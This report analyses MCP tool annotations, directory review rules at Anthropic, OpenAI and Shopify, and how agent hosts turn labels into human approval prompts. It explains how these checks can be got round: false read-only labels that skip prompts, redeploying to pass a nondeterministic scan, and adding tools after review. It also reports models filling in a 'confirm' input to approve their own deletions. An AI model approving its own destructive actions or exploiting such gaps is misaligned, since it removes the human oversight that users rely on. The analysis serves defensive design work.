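OpenAI used a simpler label before MCP existed. GPT Actions let a developer connect a customised version of ChatGPT to a web service, using a file that lists the service's operations. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, the developer can mark each operation as consequential or not. If an operation is marked as consequential, ChatGPT asks the user for confirmation every time and doesn't offer an "always allow" button. If it is marked as not consequential, ChatGPT shows the button, which the user can click to stop the prompts.

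OpenAI's example of a consequential action is booking a hotel room and paying for it. MCP's destructiveHint could miss this action because nothing gets deleted. The older flag catches it because it is based on whether an action matters rather than what kind of change it makes. "Consequential" is vaguer, and two developers might well draw the line in different places, but it is arguably a better basis for deciding when to interrupt someone.

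The flag also had a better default, based on the type of web request. When a developer left the flag out, ChatGPT treated GET requests, which by convention only fetch data, as not consequential and all other requests as consequential. A developer can break the convention, but the request type is at least part of what ChatGPT actually sends. MCP hosts can't use the message type this way, because every tool call is sent in the same kind of message, whether it reads a contact or deletes one.

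As with MCP annotations, the developer made the final decision on the label. When someone asked in *Custom GPTs* on OpenAI's forum how to stop ChatGPT confirming every call, the answer was to set the flag to false. That only made the button available, and the user still had to press it, whereas a read-only label in MCP can remove the prompt before the user ever sees it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot reads the same flag, and Microsoft advises developers to set it to true for any action with side effects. ChatGPT's newer permission settings for apps are closer to MCP's division, because users can let an app read without a prompt and still be prompted before it makes changes.

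### Proposals for new annotations

Developers have tried to fill some of the gaps. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang (2026), in *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, counted five open proposals for new annotations or closely related features in March 2026. Three would each add one flag (unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint), but no maintainer had yet sponsored any of the three.

The most substantial proposal, SEP-1913 on trust and sensitivity, comes from GitHub and OpenAI, which had run into gaps while using MCP in their own products. It would label data as well as tools. A server could mark a tool's result as sensitive or private, or warn of malicious activity, and could label each item in a list of search results separately. According to SamMorrowDrums, sensitivity marks would persist when the agent used other tools. For example, after an agent had read a patient's record, the host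 could ask before letting it send an email outside the clinic. Labels on individual tools can't show this danger because it comes from combining tools.

A mark for sensitive data also differs from the existing hints because it adds caution instead of reducing it. A host could act on the mark without trusting the server, as long as the host didn't treat unmarked data as harmless.

A trial Python version by kapil8811, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, includes categories for health, personal and financial data and for credentials such as passwords. It also has fields for where data goes and how severe an action's outcome could be, so it would cover part of what the four hints leave out. The code was still waiting for approval in April 2026.

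The March post also suggested tests for judging a new annotation. A proposal should name something a host would do differently because of the label. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, had complained that he couldn't see this in an early draft of another proposal, a broad set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. A new proposal's supporters should also say whether the label is useful when it comes from an untrusted server, and whether it helps a host reason about tools in combination. They should consider whether a private field would be enough, since MCP already lets developers attach their own data to a tool. If a label is valuable only when it is true, it belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it.

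readOnlyHint would struggle with that last test. Its main use is to let a host skip the approval prompt, and that is safe only if the label is true. The test is a sensible one, but applied strictly it would keep out most labels that remove a human check, including a future "can be undone" label.

A Tool Annotations Interest Group, led by Morrow and by Robert Reichel of OpenAI, now discusses the proposals. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, allows the group to make recommendations but not binding decisions. The charter lists four drafts for discussion: trust and sensitivity, the broad governance set, Morrow's per-call labels, and a newer one on model preferences. It does not list the three single-flag proposals.

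None of these ideas has reached the standard. The Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals has entries up to October 2026 but includes no annotation proposals. In November, Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) announced in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* that the specification would move to two releases a year, so a draft that misses one release may have to wait about six months for the next. For now, a developer can mark a booking as non-refundable in a private field, but an off-the-shelf host won't check that field.

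## What directories check before they list a tool

Annotations are optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to list tools without them in their directories. Both companies also define some annotations more strictly than the protocol does. The official MCP registry requires much less.

### Anthropic's rules for connectors

Anthropic requires every tool in its Connectors Directory to have a title and an effect label. A tool that only reads needs readOnlyHint set to true, and a tool that modifies or deletes data needs destructiveHint set to true. Developers submit a server through a web portal. According to Anthropic's submission guide, the portal fetches the server's tools, groups them into read-only and write, and flags any tool without a title or annotation.

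Anthropic also requires separate tools for reading and writing. If the address-book company offered one tool called api_request that could either fetch a contact or delete one, Anthropic would reject it, even if the tool's description included a warning. Anthropic prefers separate tools for creating, updating and deleting too. SamMorrowDrums proposed labels that change with each call, but Anthropic rejects the tools that would need them.

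The rule is about types of web request, so it doesn't clearly settle how to treat execute_sql, which can count customers or erase them depending only on the text of the command. For tools that accept free-form queries, Anthropic asks for a description that names or links to the service being queried. That helps the model write a valid query but doesn't show whether the query will delete something.

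Anthropic's Software Directory Policy bans some of the riskiest tools, those that transfer money or cryptocurrency or carry out financial transactions for users, unless Anthropic has given written permission. It also excludes advertising and most AI image, video and audio generators, so danger to the user isn't the only reason for a ban. No MCP annotation shows that a tool moves money, so Anthropic can't rely on effect labels to enforce the ban. Developers have to acknowledge the rule when they submit, and Anthropic scans each submission for compliance with its policies.

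Anthropic is more careful with links than with read-only labels. Claude normally asks the user before a connector opens a web page. A developer can list the sites the connector will open, and Claude skips the prompt for those. But the developer must own every site on the list, and Anthropic removes any others. A read-only label can also remove a prompt, but verifying the label takes more work than verifying who owns a site.

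Many developers used to leave the labels out. In an undated FAQ that was still online in April 2026, Anthropic listed missing annotations as the most common problem with submissions, responsible for 30% of rejections. By late May, Anthropic's *Connectors Directory FAQ* only pointed readers to newer documentation. The 30% figure comes from an older process in which developers filled in a form, and the share is probably lower now that the portal flags missing labels before submission. The figure also leaves out incorrect labels. A developer can fill in missing labels in a minute by marking every tool read-only, which would satisfy a check for completeness but mislabel any tool that makes changes.

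### What the Verified badge depends on

Anthropic uses an automated process to choose connectors for Verified review. It favours those that look highly useful, and developers can't apply. This is a reasonable way to allocate reviewers' time, because a fault in a popular connector affects more people, but it doesn't account for how much harm the fault could do. A popular connector that looks up recipes could get a human test while a little-used one that erases contacts does not, even though its developer declared a destructive tool on the form.

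Anthropic says that a person also reviews some submissions but doesn't explain how it picks them, so declared risk may play a part. But reviewers ask for a test account login when a connector goes to Verified review, so a Community connector that needs an account has probably reached users without anyone at Anthropic running its tools.

According to Anthropic's checklist, a connector's tools run the same way under either badge. Read-only tools can run without a prompt in Claude, so a read-only label can apparently remove the prompt whether or not reviewers have tested it. Anthropic doesn't use the Verified badge to decide whose annotations to trust, although it would be an obvious basis for doing so. The badge does affect the interface, since only Verified connectors can show embedded websites inside Claude.

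An earlier version of Anthropic's directory overview said that Verified connectors were reviewed "for security, reliability, and compatibility", but the version that replaced it says that verification isn't a security audit. Users who learned what the Verified badge meant from the earlier version may well trust it too much.

### OpenAI's rules for plugins

OpenAI began accepting apps from outside developers in December 2025, according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). It now lists them as plugins in a directory shared by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

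OpenAI requires a written justification for every tool's readOnlyHint, destructiveHint and openWorldHint. According to OpenAI's list of errors, a missing hint or justification blocks the submission, so MCP's cautious defaults for missing hints don't apply here.

The developer's justification can explain a label but can't replace it. In OpenAI's example, a developer sets readOnlyHint to false but describes the tool as "functionally read-only", and OpenAI still treats it as a tool that can write. If the tool only reads, the developer has to change the annotation on the server and have OpenAI scan the tools again. The reviewer and the host then work from the same label.

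OpenAI's definitions also close some of the gaps in MCP's. Under them, a tool is destructive if any of its modes can have an irreversible outcome, which includes deleting, overwriting, and sending messages or transactions that nobody can undo. This covers execute_sql. OpenAI also says that a tool limited to a private account or workspace isn't "open world", even if another company hosts it, so two authors labelling a search of the company wiki should now agree.

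OpenAI's definitions differ slightly from Anthropic's. Suppose the address-book company adds an archive_contact tool, which hides a contact that the user can later restore. Anthropic's rule, read literally, requires destructiveHint to be true because the tool modifies data, but OpenAI's requires it to be false because the change is reversible. The company's server would normally send the same annotation to every host, so the developer would have to break one rule or run two versions of the server.

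OpenAI's guide for developers, *Plugins*, also prohibits plugins from transferring money or cryptocurrency and from making investment trades. Plugins can sell physical goods, but in most cases the user has to complete the purchase on the seller's own website. There, the buyer can check the item and price before paying, whatever label the tool has. Plugins are also banned from collecting payment card details, protected health information, government identity numbers and passwords.

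OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* describes how developers submit a plugin for review. The developer first verifies their identity and uploads the package. OpenAI runs automated checks, connects to the server and scans its tools. The developer proves control of the server's web address by posting a code there. Some errors block the submission, but the developer can send other findings on to the review team. For a plugin with an MCP server, the developer also supplies a video, five examples of requests the plugin should handle, three it should not handle, and a test account if users have to sign in.

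One of OpenAI's sample plugins can search and read notes but can't change them, and it lists "Delete all my notes" as a request to refuse. A test like this could expose a false read-only label. But the developer writes the examples, and five examples may not cover every tool on a large server, though OpenAI's reviewers can try other requests. Anthropic's Verified review tests every tool.

OpenAI's daily scans after publication cover both new and changed tools. The address-book company could therefore get a plugin approved with only search_contacts and add delete_contact a week later. The review team considers the new tool if the automated checks hold it back and the developer appeals, but otherwise may never see it.

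### Shopify's separate places for reading and acting

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, lets outside developers add tools to its AI assistant, Sidekick. Tools that search or fetch information go in a data extension, and tools that change something go in an action extension. Developers label a tool by choosing its extension, which determines what Shopify's safety scan flags. For example, a tool that creates a discount breaks the rules in a data extension but belongs in an action extension.

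*Sidekick app tools extension repeatedly blocked by safety scan*, a thread on Shopify's developer forum, shows that even this simple division can be hard to apply. A developer's data extension included tools that prepared a link to a partly completed form. The tools saved nothing, and the shop owner would open the form and choose whether to save it. The developer rewrote the descriptions between attempts, but the scan blocked the extension three times without naming the tool or rule at fault.

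Shopify staff said that preparing a draft counts as a change, even if the shop's data doesn't change until the owner saves it, and that tool names containing words like "draft" or "toggle" could trigger the scan. That seems a poor result, because a form that the owner checks before saving is one of the safest ways for an agent to make a change. But the rule makes the boundary easier to enforce, since a scanner doesn't have to determine whether a person will look at the form.

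The developer then deployed the same version twice, minutes apart. The scan blocked it the first time and passed it the second. Shopify confirmed that the two were identical, and said that the scan uses a large language model whose verdicts aren't always consistent, especially in borderline cases. Staff advised developers who believed their tools were clean to try deploying the same version again.

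That helps dishonest developers as well as honest ones. Suppose the scan catches a falsely labelled tool nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent. Someone who deploys the tool ten times has about a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a blatant violation should fail every time, but a directory that relies on such a scan should at least notice repeated attempts.

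The scan also runs after deployment. If it blocks an extension, the rest of the app keeps working, but Sidekick stops offering that app's tools until a version passes. Nothing in the thread suggests that a person normally looks at the tools before Sidekick offers them. In this case, staff examined the blocked versions because the developer complained.

### What open registries check

The official MCP registry opened in September 2025 to give other directories a common source of listings. Model Context Protocol (2025) describes the registry's contents as self-reported by server maintainers. Users can report a bad listing, and the registry's maintainers can then take it down.

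The automatic checks that Model Context Protocol describes cover only ownership of the name and the format of the fields. They don't cover a tool's annotations, which the server sends when a host connects.

Under the Model Context Protocol registry's moderation policy, maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers for being buggy or having security vulnerabilities. Mislabelling a tool isn't grounds for removal either, unless the tool amounts to malware. After a server is deleted, its record usually stays available with a changed status, and other directories decide whether to drop it.

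Relying on code-hosting sites for security scans makes sense for servers that people download, but the registry also accepts remote servers, which run on the developer's own machines and may have no downloadable package to scan. In that case, only the directories that copy the listing, such as GitHub's, would be left to check the address-book company's server. The maintainers expect those directories to moderate more closely.

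Those directories may check how well a project is run rather than whether its tools are dangerous. The software company Stacklok publishes criteria for the registry of its ToolHive product, including an open-source licence, a scoring system, and manual review of qualities such as documentation and the strength of the developer community. The criteria also describe tiers such as "Verified" and "Experimental/Community", with minimum numbers of maintainers and GitHub stars, which users give a project to bookmark it. A project with a very popular tool for deleting files could earn a high score. The criteria are sensible signs of a well-run project, but a user who knows Anthropic's badge could easily misread a "Verified" tier based on them.

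| What the directory checks | Anthropic | OpenAI | Official MCP registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | A paid Claude plan; no technical proof of who owns the web address | Verified identity and control of the web address | Control of the web address or GitHub account in the server's name |
| Effect labels | readOnlyHint or destructiveHint on every tool | Three hints on every tool, each with a written justification | Not checked |
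| Tools that both read and write | Refused, at least when the type of web request varies | Accepted, but labelled by the worst thing they can do | Not checked |
| Money transfers | Refused without written permission | Refused | No rule against them |
| Testing | Every tool, for Verified connectors | The developer's test cases, for plugins with MCP servers | None |

The stricter directories are also far smaller. Anthropic's *Observability for developers building connectors* reports over 300 third-party connectors in its directory. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) found 124,267 distinct server projects in 17 marketplaces. Most published tools have therefore never had to meet Anthropic's or OpenAI's labelling rules.

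### Subject categories and risk

Anthropic's submission form asks for one to five subject categories, and OpenAI's package format has a field for one. Neither company says the choice affects how it reviews the tools. But Anthropic does say that connectors for finance, law, medicine and insurance must not enable irreversible or high-consequence actions unless the user explicitly confirms them.

This rule is understandable because a wrong insurance claim can do more damage than a wrong playlist. But it wouldn't cover delete_contact, which is also irreversible, because an address book isn't in any of those fields. Claude would then ask only because the tool is labeled destructive.

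Whether categories identify dangerous tools depends partly on how narrow they are. Marketplaces give each server one or more broad categories, though a server may contain dozens of tools that do different things. Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tools from the code of the servers they found and used language models, with some human checking, to sort them by what they do. They started from 18 subjects and divided each until the tools in a group could replace one another, which produced 58,915 groups.

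Software development alone contained 8,213 of these groups, and the largest held only 0.8% of the subject's tools. A reviewer who sees the label "software development" therefore learns almost nothing about what a particular tool does. The team also found a problem with sorting tools automatically. A common method represents the meanings of descriptions as lists of numbers and compares them, but it separates topics better than operations. It places create_issue and delete_issue close together because both are about issues, although the difference is crucial to a person deciding whether to allow a call.

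The team then ran a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code, and got usable results for 66,912 tools. Of these, 1,044 (1.56%) produced a security alert. The researchers looked closely at ten groups of interchangeable tools, and every group contained some tools with alerts and some without. So a reviewer can't use even a very precise category to determine which tools have suspicious code.

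The researchers chose the ten groups to include every type of alert, so the groups aren't typical, and an alert marks a possible flaw rather than a confirmed one. The alerts also concern careless code, such as a failure to check inputs, so a perfectly written delete_contact tool would produce none even though it deletes data. The study covers only servers with public code, while many connectors in company directories run remotely and their code is private.

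*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing what tools can do. The researchers collected 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers on GitHub. Two researchers read each server's documentation and assigned the server to a subject. The team used a language model to sort the tools by function, then checked and merged the groups by hand.

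Developer tools were the most common subject, with 29% of the servers, followed by design with 18% and data management with 17%. Among the tools, 7.1% accessed databases, 6.1% accessed files and 5.0% ran terminal commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. These sensitive abilities appeared across subjects, so someone who reviewed only the developer tools would miss some of them.

Neither study measures exactly how many dangerous tools a reviewer would catch by checking certain categories, and Shi and colleagues' "database access" covers both reading and deleting. But the evidence, together with Stein's finding that medical servers mostly do low-stakes work, suggests that subject category alone is a poor way to choose tools for review. It is more useful for spotting a mismatch, such as a design tool that runs terminal commands.

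Shi and colleagues also found that only 325 of the 1,856 tools had any annotations, so most would fail the labelling checks at Anthropic and OpenAI. About 65% of the tools had a description that stated only their basic function, typically in a single sentence. A description like "Sync contacts" gives a scanner very little to compare with the label. To learn whether syncing deletes anything, someone would have to run the tool or read its code.

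### What brings in a human reviewer

Anthropic and OpenAI require effect labels for listing and can reject a plugin if a label is wrong. But neither has published a rule that sends a tool to a human reviewer because its author labelled it destructive. Most of the published triggers for human review concern other things.

At Anthropic, the main reason for closer review is a connector's usefulness, but there is also a technical reason. Anthropic won't publish a connector that uses a separate server address for each customer until it has passed Verified review. OpenAI gives extra manual review to plugins that embed other websites in their interface, and often doesn't approve them for wide distribution. In both cases, a declaration about how the software is built leads to a closer look. This resembles Google's procedure for powerful permissions, except that the declaration doesn't concern what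 the tools can do to a user's data.

OpenAI's review team also sees plugins with MCP servers when developers first submit them, along with any unresolved findings from the automated checks. Later, a developer's appeal or a user's complaint can prompt another human review. Developers appeal when a scan has held back a tool, so appeals direct reviewers to tools the software has already flagged. A falsely labelled tool that looks harmless would not be flagged, so its developer would have no reason to appeal.

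Subject categories and trust badges mainly help people browse, though a badge also records that some review has taken place. Directories seem to rely more on popularity than on categories or badges to decide what users see. Anthropic ranks connectors by how much people use them, and OpenAI may feature or suggest plugins that prove useful and satisfy users. Neither company's published ranking criteria include how dangerous a tool is.

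Anthropic and OpenAI already collect enough information to send tools with conflicting declarations to a reviewer. This would be harder to exploit than sending every tool labelled destructive, which would mainly catch developers who label their tools honestly. If an address-book company labels all its tools read-only but its sign-in page asks for permission to change contacts, one of those statements is suspicious. The company can't easily hide the conflict by dropping the permission, because a tool that deletes contacts would then fail unless the company stores the contacts itself.

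Some legitimate tools would also look suspicious, as Shopify's developers found. Blocking them all would be unfair, but a person could review and clear them. OpenAI planned a similar step after its safety scanner wrongly flagged connectors that only read directory data. According to a reply in *MCP connector rejected with {“detail”:”Connector is not safe”}*, a thread on its developer forum, a fix would replace the automatic block with an internal review.

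## How agent applications turn labels into approval prompts

Once a user has connected the address-book server, the host determines whether a person has to approve a call to delete_contact. The code for this check can be very short, but many popular open-source hosts don't run one by default.

### Five rules for asking

When the model requests a tool call, a host can follow one of five simple rules:

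1. Always ask.
2. Ask unless the tool has a read-only label.
3. Ask unless the tool has a read-only or non-destructive label.
4. Ask only if the tool has a destructive label.
5. Never ask.

The table shows what each rule does with delete_contact under different labels. "Non-destructive" means that the author has set destructiveHint to false.

| Rule | No label | Destructive | Non-destructive | Read-only |
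|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| Ask unless read-only | Asks | Asks | Asks | Runs |
| Ask unless read-only or non-destructive | Asks | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Ask only if destructive | Runs | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Never ask | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

If an application asks for approval unless a tool is labeled read-only, an author can remove the prompt only by claiming that the tool changes nothing. If the application also exempts tools labeled non-destructive, the prompt becomes easier to avoid, even honestly, because an author can fairly label an email tool non-destructive.

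"Ask only if destructive" is the only rule under which labeling a tool destructive adds an approval prompt. It is also the only rule under which forgetting to label a tool removes the prompt.

### What six products do by default

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how 41 open-source hosts, including four of the products below, handle an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation. The entries for Claude and ChatGPT come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation.

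| Product | Default behaviour | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Asks about every call | Always ask |
| VS Code | Asks unless the tool has a read-only label or its server runs in a sandbox | Ask unless read-only |
| Claude | Asks unless read-only, for connectors in Anthropic's directory | Ask unless read-only |
| Codex CLI | Asks unless the tool is read-only, or both non-destructive and closed-world | Between the second and third rules |
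| ChatGPT | Allows low-risk actions, and may ask about or refuse riskier ones | None of the five |
| Cline | Runs every MCP call | Never ask |

Changing the label on delete_contact does not affect the approval prompt in Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, or in Cline, a coding assistant that works inside a code editor.

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, starts at a level called Manual permissions. At this level, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the user must confirm any action that isn't automatically approved. The user can pre-approve one tool or a whole server, or switch the session to "Allow all", which runs every action without confirmation. VS Code always uses "Allow all" for sessions that work in a separate copy of a project. The copy limits the damage an agent can do to the project's files, but it wouldn't protect contacts stored on the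 address-book company's server.

Anthropic requires every tool in its directory to be labelled read-only or destructive, so Claude would treat those tools the same way under "ask unless read-only" and "ask only if destructive". If a user adds a server by hand, an unlabelled tool on it would trigger an approval prompt under the first rule but not the second. Anthropic's checklist for directory connectors doesn't cover that case.

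ChatGPT has up to four app permission settings, depending on the account and the app. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, "Always ask" requires approval even for reading, "Allow read actions" requires it only for changes, and "Allow all actions" doesn't require it. "Allow low-risk actions" applies unless another policy overrides it. OpenAI lists sending an email, deleting a record and making a purchase as examples of actions that may need additional review. The user can also change the setting from a prompt by allowing all future low-risk actions or, in some cases, all supported actions.

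In ChatGPT's developer mode, OpenAI treats any tool without the read-only label, readOnlyHint, as a write action, and write actions require confirmation by default. *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* says that confirmation can depend on the app's permissions, the action's context and its potential impact. OpenAI doesn't publish how much a tool's label affects its assessment of the tool's risk.

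In *Quick Fix*, Taylor reports that developer mode showed all his tools as write tools, although they only fetched data from a blogging site. He fixed this by adding readOnlyHint and openWorldHint, without changing what the tools do.

Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, is the only one of the six that uses three of the four hints. It normally skips the prompt for a read-only tool. It also skips the prompt for a tool that is both non-destructive and closed-world, meaning it doesn't reach external systems. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a destructive label always requires approval, even if the tool also has a contradictory read-only label.

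Codex CLI uses openWorldHint in deciding whether to ask for approval, so the hint's vague definition can affect which actions a person reviews. Outreach, a software company, labels all its MCP tools open-world because they reach the company's own servers, so Codex CLI would ask before running an Outreach tool that only adds a record. OpenAI's definition for its plugin directory doesn't count a tool limited to a private account as open-world. A developer who followed that definition could label an identical tool closed-world, and Codex CLI would run it without asking.

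Codex gained an optional "writes" mode in July 2026. According to *The Writes Mode* (2026), this mode runs read-only tools without asking and asks about everything else, and the user can't make it remember an approval. The article also says that Codex's ordinary automatic mode runs unlabelled tools without asking, which would make it close to "ask only if destructive". Yao and colleagues contradict this for ordinary MCP calls, and their evidence is probably better because they checked the code path directly in the source.

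### When a destructive label leads to a block

Some hosts can block calls to tools labelled destructive. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* describes a Codex setting that disables an app's tools if they are labelled destructive. A user who turned it on would lose access to a delete_contact tool correctly labelled destructive but could still run a version falsely labelled read-only.

ChatGPT may have done something similar without the user choosing it. *Android ChatGPT blocks Apps SDK widget app destructive tool before MCP*, a thread on OpenAI's forum with test logs from May 2026, gives a mapping app developer's account of a delete_zone tool labeled as destructive. On the web and iOS, ChatGPT showed a prompt every time and ran the tool after the user approved. On Android, no prompt appeared and the call never reached the developer's server. A harmless test tool with similar labels failed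 the same way, while a tool that created maps worked.

The Dropbox app produced a prompt on the same Android phone, so the fault may have involved the mapping app's interface. A representative on the forum asked the developer to keep the destructive label and passed the case to a support team, but the thread ends without an explanation. According to OpenAI's help page, some versions of the product may deny a sensitive action where others would ask for approval. The forum thread is one person's report about an app still in development, and it may describe a bug. Still, the developer had labelled the tool correctly, and the feature didn't work on Android.

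### What 41 hosts do by default

Yao and colleagues studied 41 hosts: 25 applications, such as coding agents and chat programs, and 16 software development kits (SDKs), which programmers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced each host's code from the model's request to the tool call. A second agent from another company independently traced 20 of the hosts and reached the same result for each.

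| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | SDKs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a person, with a few exceptions | 7 | 0 |
| Decides from the labels (Codex CLI) | 1 | 0 |
| Uses a language model to classify the call (Qwen Code) | 1 | 0 |
| Has no approval step | 16 | 16 |

The destructive label had an effect in only two of the 41 hosts, Codex CLI and Qwen Code. Of the other 39, 32 have no approval step and ignore the label, and seven prompt for approval whether or not a tool has the label.

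VS Code is one of those seven, although it does use the readOnlyHint label. It asks for approval before running delete_contact whether the tool has a destructive label or no label, but stops asking if the tool has a read-only label. A study of whether destructive labels add prompts would therefore show no effect in VS Code, even though a false read-only label can remove a prompt.

According to the Model Context Protocol, the first three hints, including destructiveHint, mostly help a host decide whether to ask the user before calling a tool. Almost none of these hosts use destructiveHint for this purpose, so marking a dangerous tool as destructive usually gives the user no extra protection, at least in open-source software.

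SDKs are components, and their makers expect programmers to design the finished application, so the result for SDKs is less alarming than it looks. Seven of the 16 offer a dedicated approval option, and five more have a general way to intercept a tool call. But none of them turns approval on by default, so a programmer who follows the basic instructions will build an agent that calls tools without asking for approval.

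The 16 applications are harder to excuse because people can install and use them as they are. They include the chat programs LibreChat and Open WebUI and the agent Goose. Three of the 16 have narrower checks that miss an ordinary deletion. LobeHub, for instance, prompts the user about blacklisted shell commands and access to credential files, but it would run delete_contact without a prompt on a server the user added.

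Hosts also differ in what they do when nobody can answer an approval prompt. Codex CLI refused Yao and colleagues' test deletions when it ran without an interactive user, because no one could approve them. Crush, another coding agent, normally asks about MCP calls but approves them automatically in such runs, so putting it in an unattended script moves it from the first rule to the last.

The researchers chose popular projects in each category, so 32 out of 41 is not an estimate for all MCP hosts. The figure also describes new installations, and many users will have changed their settings.

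### Why another study found more approval steps

Majeed and colleagues found a blocking approval step in 37.2% of 1,723 applications. Eight of Yao and colleagues' 25 applications (32%) have one, if we count Codex CLI but not Qwen Code's classifier. Including the SDKs lowers the share to about 20%.

The two studies differ mainly in what they counted. Majeed and colleagues looked for code that clearly stops a tool call until a person answers, while Yao and colleagues looked at whether a new user would encounter such a step with the default settings.

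Both studies cover the desktop chat program 5ire. Majeed and colleagues say it asks before each call and lets the user choose whether to allow the tool always, once or never. Yao and colleagues found no approval step in its default path. The program could have changed between the studies, but an approval feature that is off by default would also explain the disagreement.

The samples also differ. Majeed and colleagues searched GitHub for MCP applications with at least ten stars. About 31% of those they found are tools for testing AI systems or components that manage servers, and some of these may have no ordinary user to ask. The language model that classified the applications read at most 20 selected code files when it looked for human controls, so it could have missed an approval step elsewhere. For both reasons, the 37.2% could be too low for the chat programs and assistants that people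 use. As a measure of default protection, it is too high because it counts optional features.

A much more common control, found in 77.2% of the applications, lets the user enable or disable servers or tools in advance. If the switch works for individual tools, someone could turn off delete_contact and keep search_contacts. For a tool the user never needs, this is a stronger protection than a prompt because it doesn't depend on the user noticing a dangerous call.

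An enable switch doesn't help someone who occasionally wants to delete a contact, because once they enable the tool, the model can call it for any contact unless the application also has an approval step. The most common combination, a log and an enable switch with no approval step, appeared in 40.0% of applications. A further 20.0% had neither a switch nor an approval step.

### When the server asks the user

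A server can also request confirmation itself through an MCP feature called elicitation. When the model calls delete_contact, the server sends the host a structured question before deleting the contact. The host shows the question to the user and returns the answer, and the server then deletes the contact or cancels the deletion.

This only works if the host supports elicitation and has declared that support to the server. Otherwise, the server must either delete the contact without an answer (failing open) or refuse to delete it (failing closed). The MCP specification doesn't say which it should do.

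Yao and colleagues measured how servers handle this in a sample of 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry. From the 17,554 repositories that met their criteria, they took the 200 with the most stars and chose 800 of the rest at random. A program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on their names, labels, descriptions and confirmation code. The researchers set aside 100 tools they had used to develop the program, then drew a sample of 366.

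Two language models from different companies labelled each of the 366 tools, and a third resolved any differences between their labels. They classified 269 as destructive, meaning that some call to the tool could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They also placed each tool in one of five tiers, based on how the server confirms an action by default. The shares below are estimates for all destructive tools in the eligible repositories, including those the program failed to flag.

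| Tier | What the server does | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Acts without confirmation and sends no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Sends a destructive label but acts without confirmation | 20% |
| T2 | Accepts a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user if the host can relay the question, and otherwise acts anyway | 0.2% |
| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

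About 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% confidence interval: 82% to 95%). The split between the first two tiers is much less certain, and the share of tools in T0 could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 88%. The program had missed 83% of the destructive tools in the 40 repositories that the researchers examined in full, so the overall estimates depend heavily on those 40.

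Two human annotators checked 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels and agreed on the tier for 58. They disagreed with the models about whether five tools were destructive. In each case, the models had labeled an action destructive that the annotators considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

T2 doesn't require review by anyone outside the model, although it is easy to mistake for real protection. For example, delete_contact might refuse to run unless the call sets an input called "confirm" to "true". The model fills in the inputs, so it can approve its own deletion, as several models did in Yao and colleagues' live tests. The check may still catch an accidental call.

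Only 19 of the 1,000 repositories used elicitation by default before destructive actions, covering 168 tools in total. If the host couldn't relay the question to the user, 30 of those tools would proceed without confirmation, 100 would accept confirmation from the model instead, and 38 would refuse to run.

Some server developers rely on the host to ask for approval. Yao and colleagues cite a server for the mapping program QGIS that skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Outreach similarly tells developers in its documentation that a host should prompt before running a destructive tool. That is reasonable to expect of Claude or VS Code, but if the host has no approval step, a server that relies on it will run destructive tools without anyone being asked.

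### Pairing tools with hosts

Whether a person reviews a deletion depends on the combination of server and host, so Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each host. Their records of the 25 applications give the following results for three versions of delete_contact, all labeled destructive.

| What the server does | A person approves and the tool runs | A person approves but the server refuses | The server refuses and nobody is asked | A language model decides | The tool runs unapproved |
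|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only sends the label | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| Asks if it can, otherwise acts | 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Asks if it can, otherwise refuses | 7 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The six odd cases in the last row arise because the server can't detect the host's prompt. In Gemini CLI, for example, the user would approve the deletion, and the server would then reject it because Gemini CLI can't relay the server's confirmation request. In VS Code and Codex CLI, which support elicitation, the user might have to approve the same deletion twice.

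The researchers combined the results for all 269 tools, giving more weight to those that represented more of the registry. In 60.7% of the pairings between a tool and one of the 25 applications, the tool would run with no enforced approval. This is close to the 64% of applications that have no approval step, because servers request approval or refuse the call in only about 3% of pairings. With the SDKs included, the share that would run without enforced approval is 74.9%.

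The result depends heavily on which hosts are in the list. Adding seven closed-source products, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers the applications' share from 60.7% to 47.5%. If no destructive tool could run unapproved on any of the seven, the new share would be 47.4% (60.7% × 25/32). So by the researchers' classification, the closed products stop almost every unapproved destructive call by default. However, the researchers classified these products from documentation and couldn't trace their code.

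Neither percentage measures how many people are unprotected. A little-used chat program counts as much as Claude Desktop, and a tool nobody calls can count as much as one people use every day. Both percentages are also based on default settings, so they don't account for people who have turned off prompts in VS Code or turned on an optional approval step in another host. If most people use the closed products, the share of actual calls that run unapproved by default could be much lower than 47.5%.

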